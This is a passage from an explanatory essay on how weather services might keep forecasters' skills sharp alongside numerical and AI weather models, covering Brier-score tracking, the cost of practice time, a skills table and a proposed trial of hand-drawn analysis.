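In each written forecast, the junior forecaster gives probabilities for three events in the next 12 hours, such as fog at the airport. That makes nine probabilities a week and 117 in 13 weeks. Software calculates Brier scores for the forecaster and for the guidance on the same events, so that a spell of difficult weather doesn't look like a loss of skill.

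Suppose the forecaster scores 0.18 in the first 13 weeks and 0.17 in the next 13, while the guidance goes from 0.12 to 0.13. The forecaster's score has barely improved, but the gap has narrowed from 0.06 to 0.04 in harder weather. That is encouraging but could be chance. If the difference between the two scores typically varies by 0.2 from one event to the next, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 0.026, which is larger than the 0.02 improvement. A supervisor should therefore also read the forecaster's reasons and record how often the forecaster spotted a real error in the guidance, since over a year that record may be more useful than the score.

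### Is this practice a waste of time?

Three and a half hours a week is about 160 hours a year, or four working weeks. A short-staffed service could use that time to fill shifts or advise emergency managers. Forecasters no longer need to produce three-day pressure forecasts by hand. The Seattle results also give the objection some support, since practice did little to improve rain forecasts when the models were already good.

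The objection is weaker for skills that forecasters use to check the models. WMO's *Numerical Weather Prediction Skills and Knowledge for Operational Meteorologists*, a draft list of skills, states that the purpose of analysing observations is to let meteorologists evaluate how the models perform. The table separates these skills from those that software has mostly replaced.

| Needed to check a model | Not needed to check a model |
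|---|---|
| Spotting an observation that contradicts the model's analysis | Drawing neat, evenly spaced pressure lines |
| Explaining what should happen next and what would disprove it | Calculating the weather several days ahead by hand |
| Knowing how local hills and coasts change the weather | Smoothing temperatures across a map |
| Understanding what a verification score rewards | Averaging several models' forecasts by hand |

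Local knowledge remains useful partly because global learned models have coarse resolution. In WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026), NOAA's Carley says that AIGFS may give forecasters a better track for a coastal storm, but they still need to combine it with higher-resolution physics-based models and what they know of the local area.

Experienced forecasters can manage with less practice than juniors. Four one-hour simulations and 20 short analyses would take them about 11 hours a year. They could do more if their scores fell or a new model arrived.

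Drawing the map by hand is the hardest exercise to justify. It makes the forecaster look at every report, but searching a computer-drawn map for reports that don't fit might do the same, probably in half the time. A service could randomly assign new forecasters to one exercise or the other for six months, then give them all the same replayed cases with errors in the model's analysis. If both groups found the same number of errors, the service could stop teaching people to draw the map by hand.
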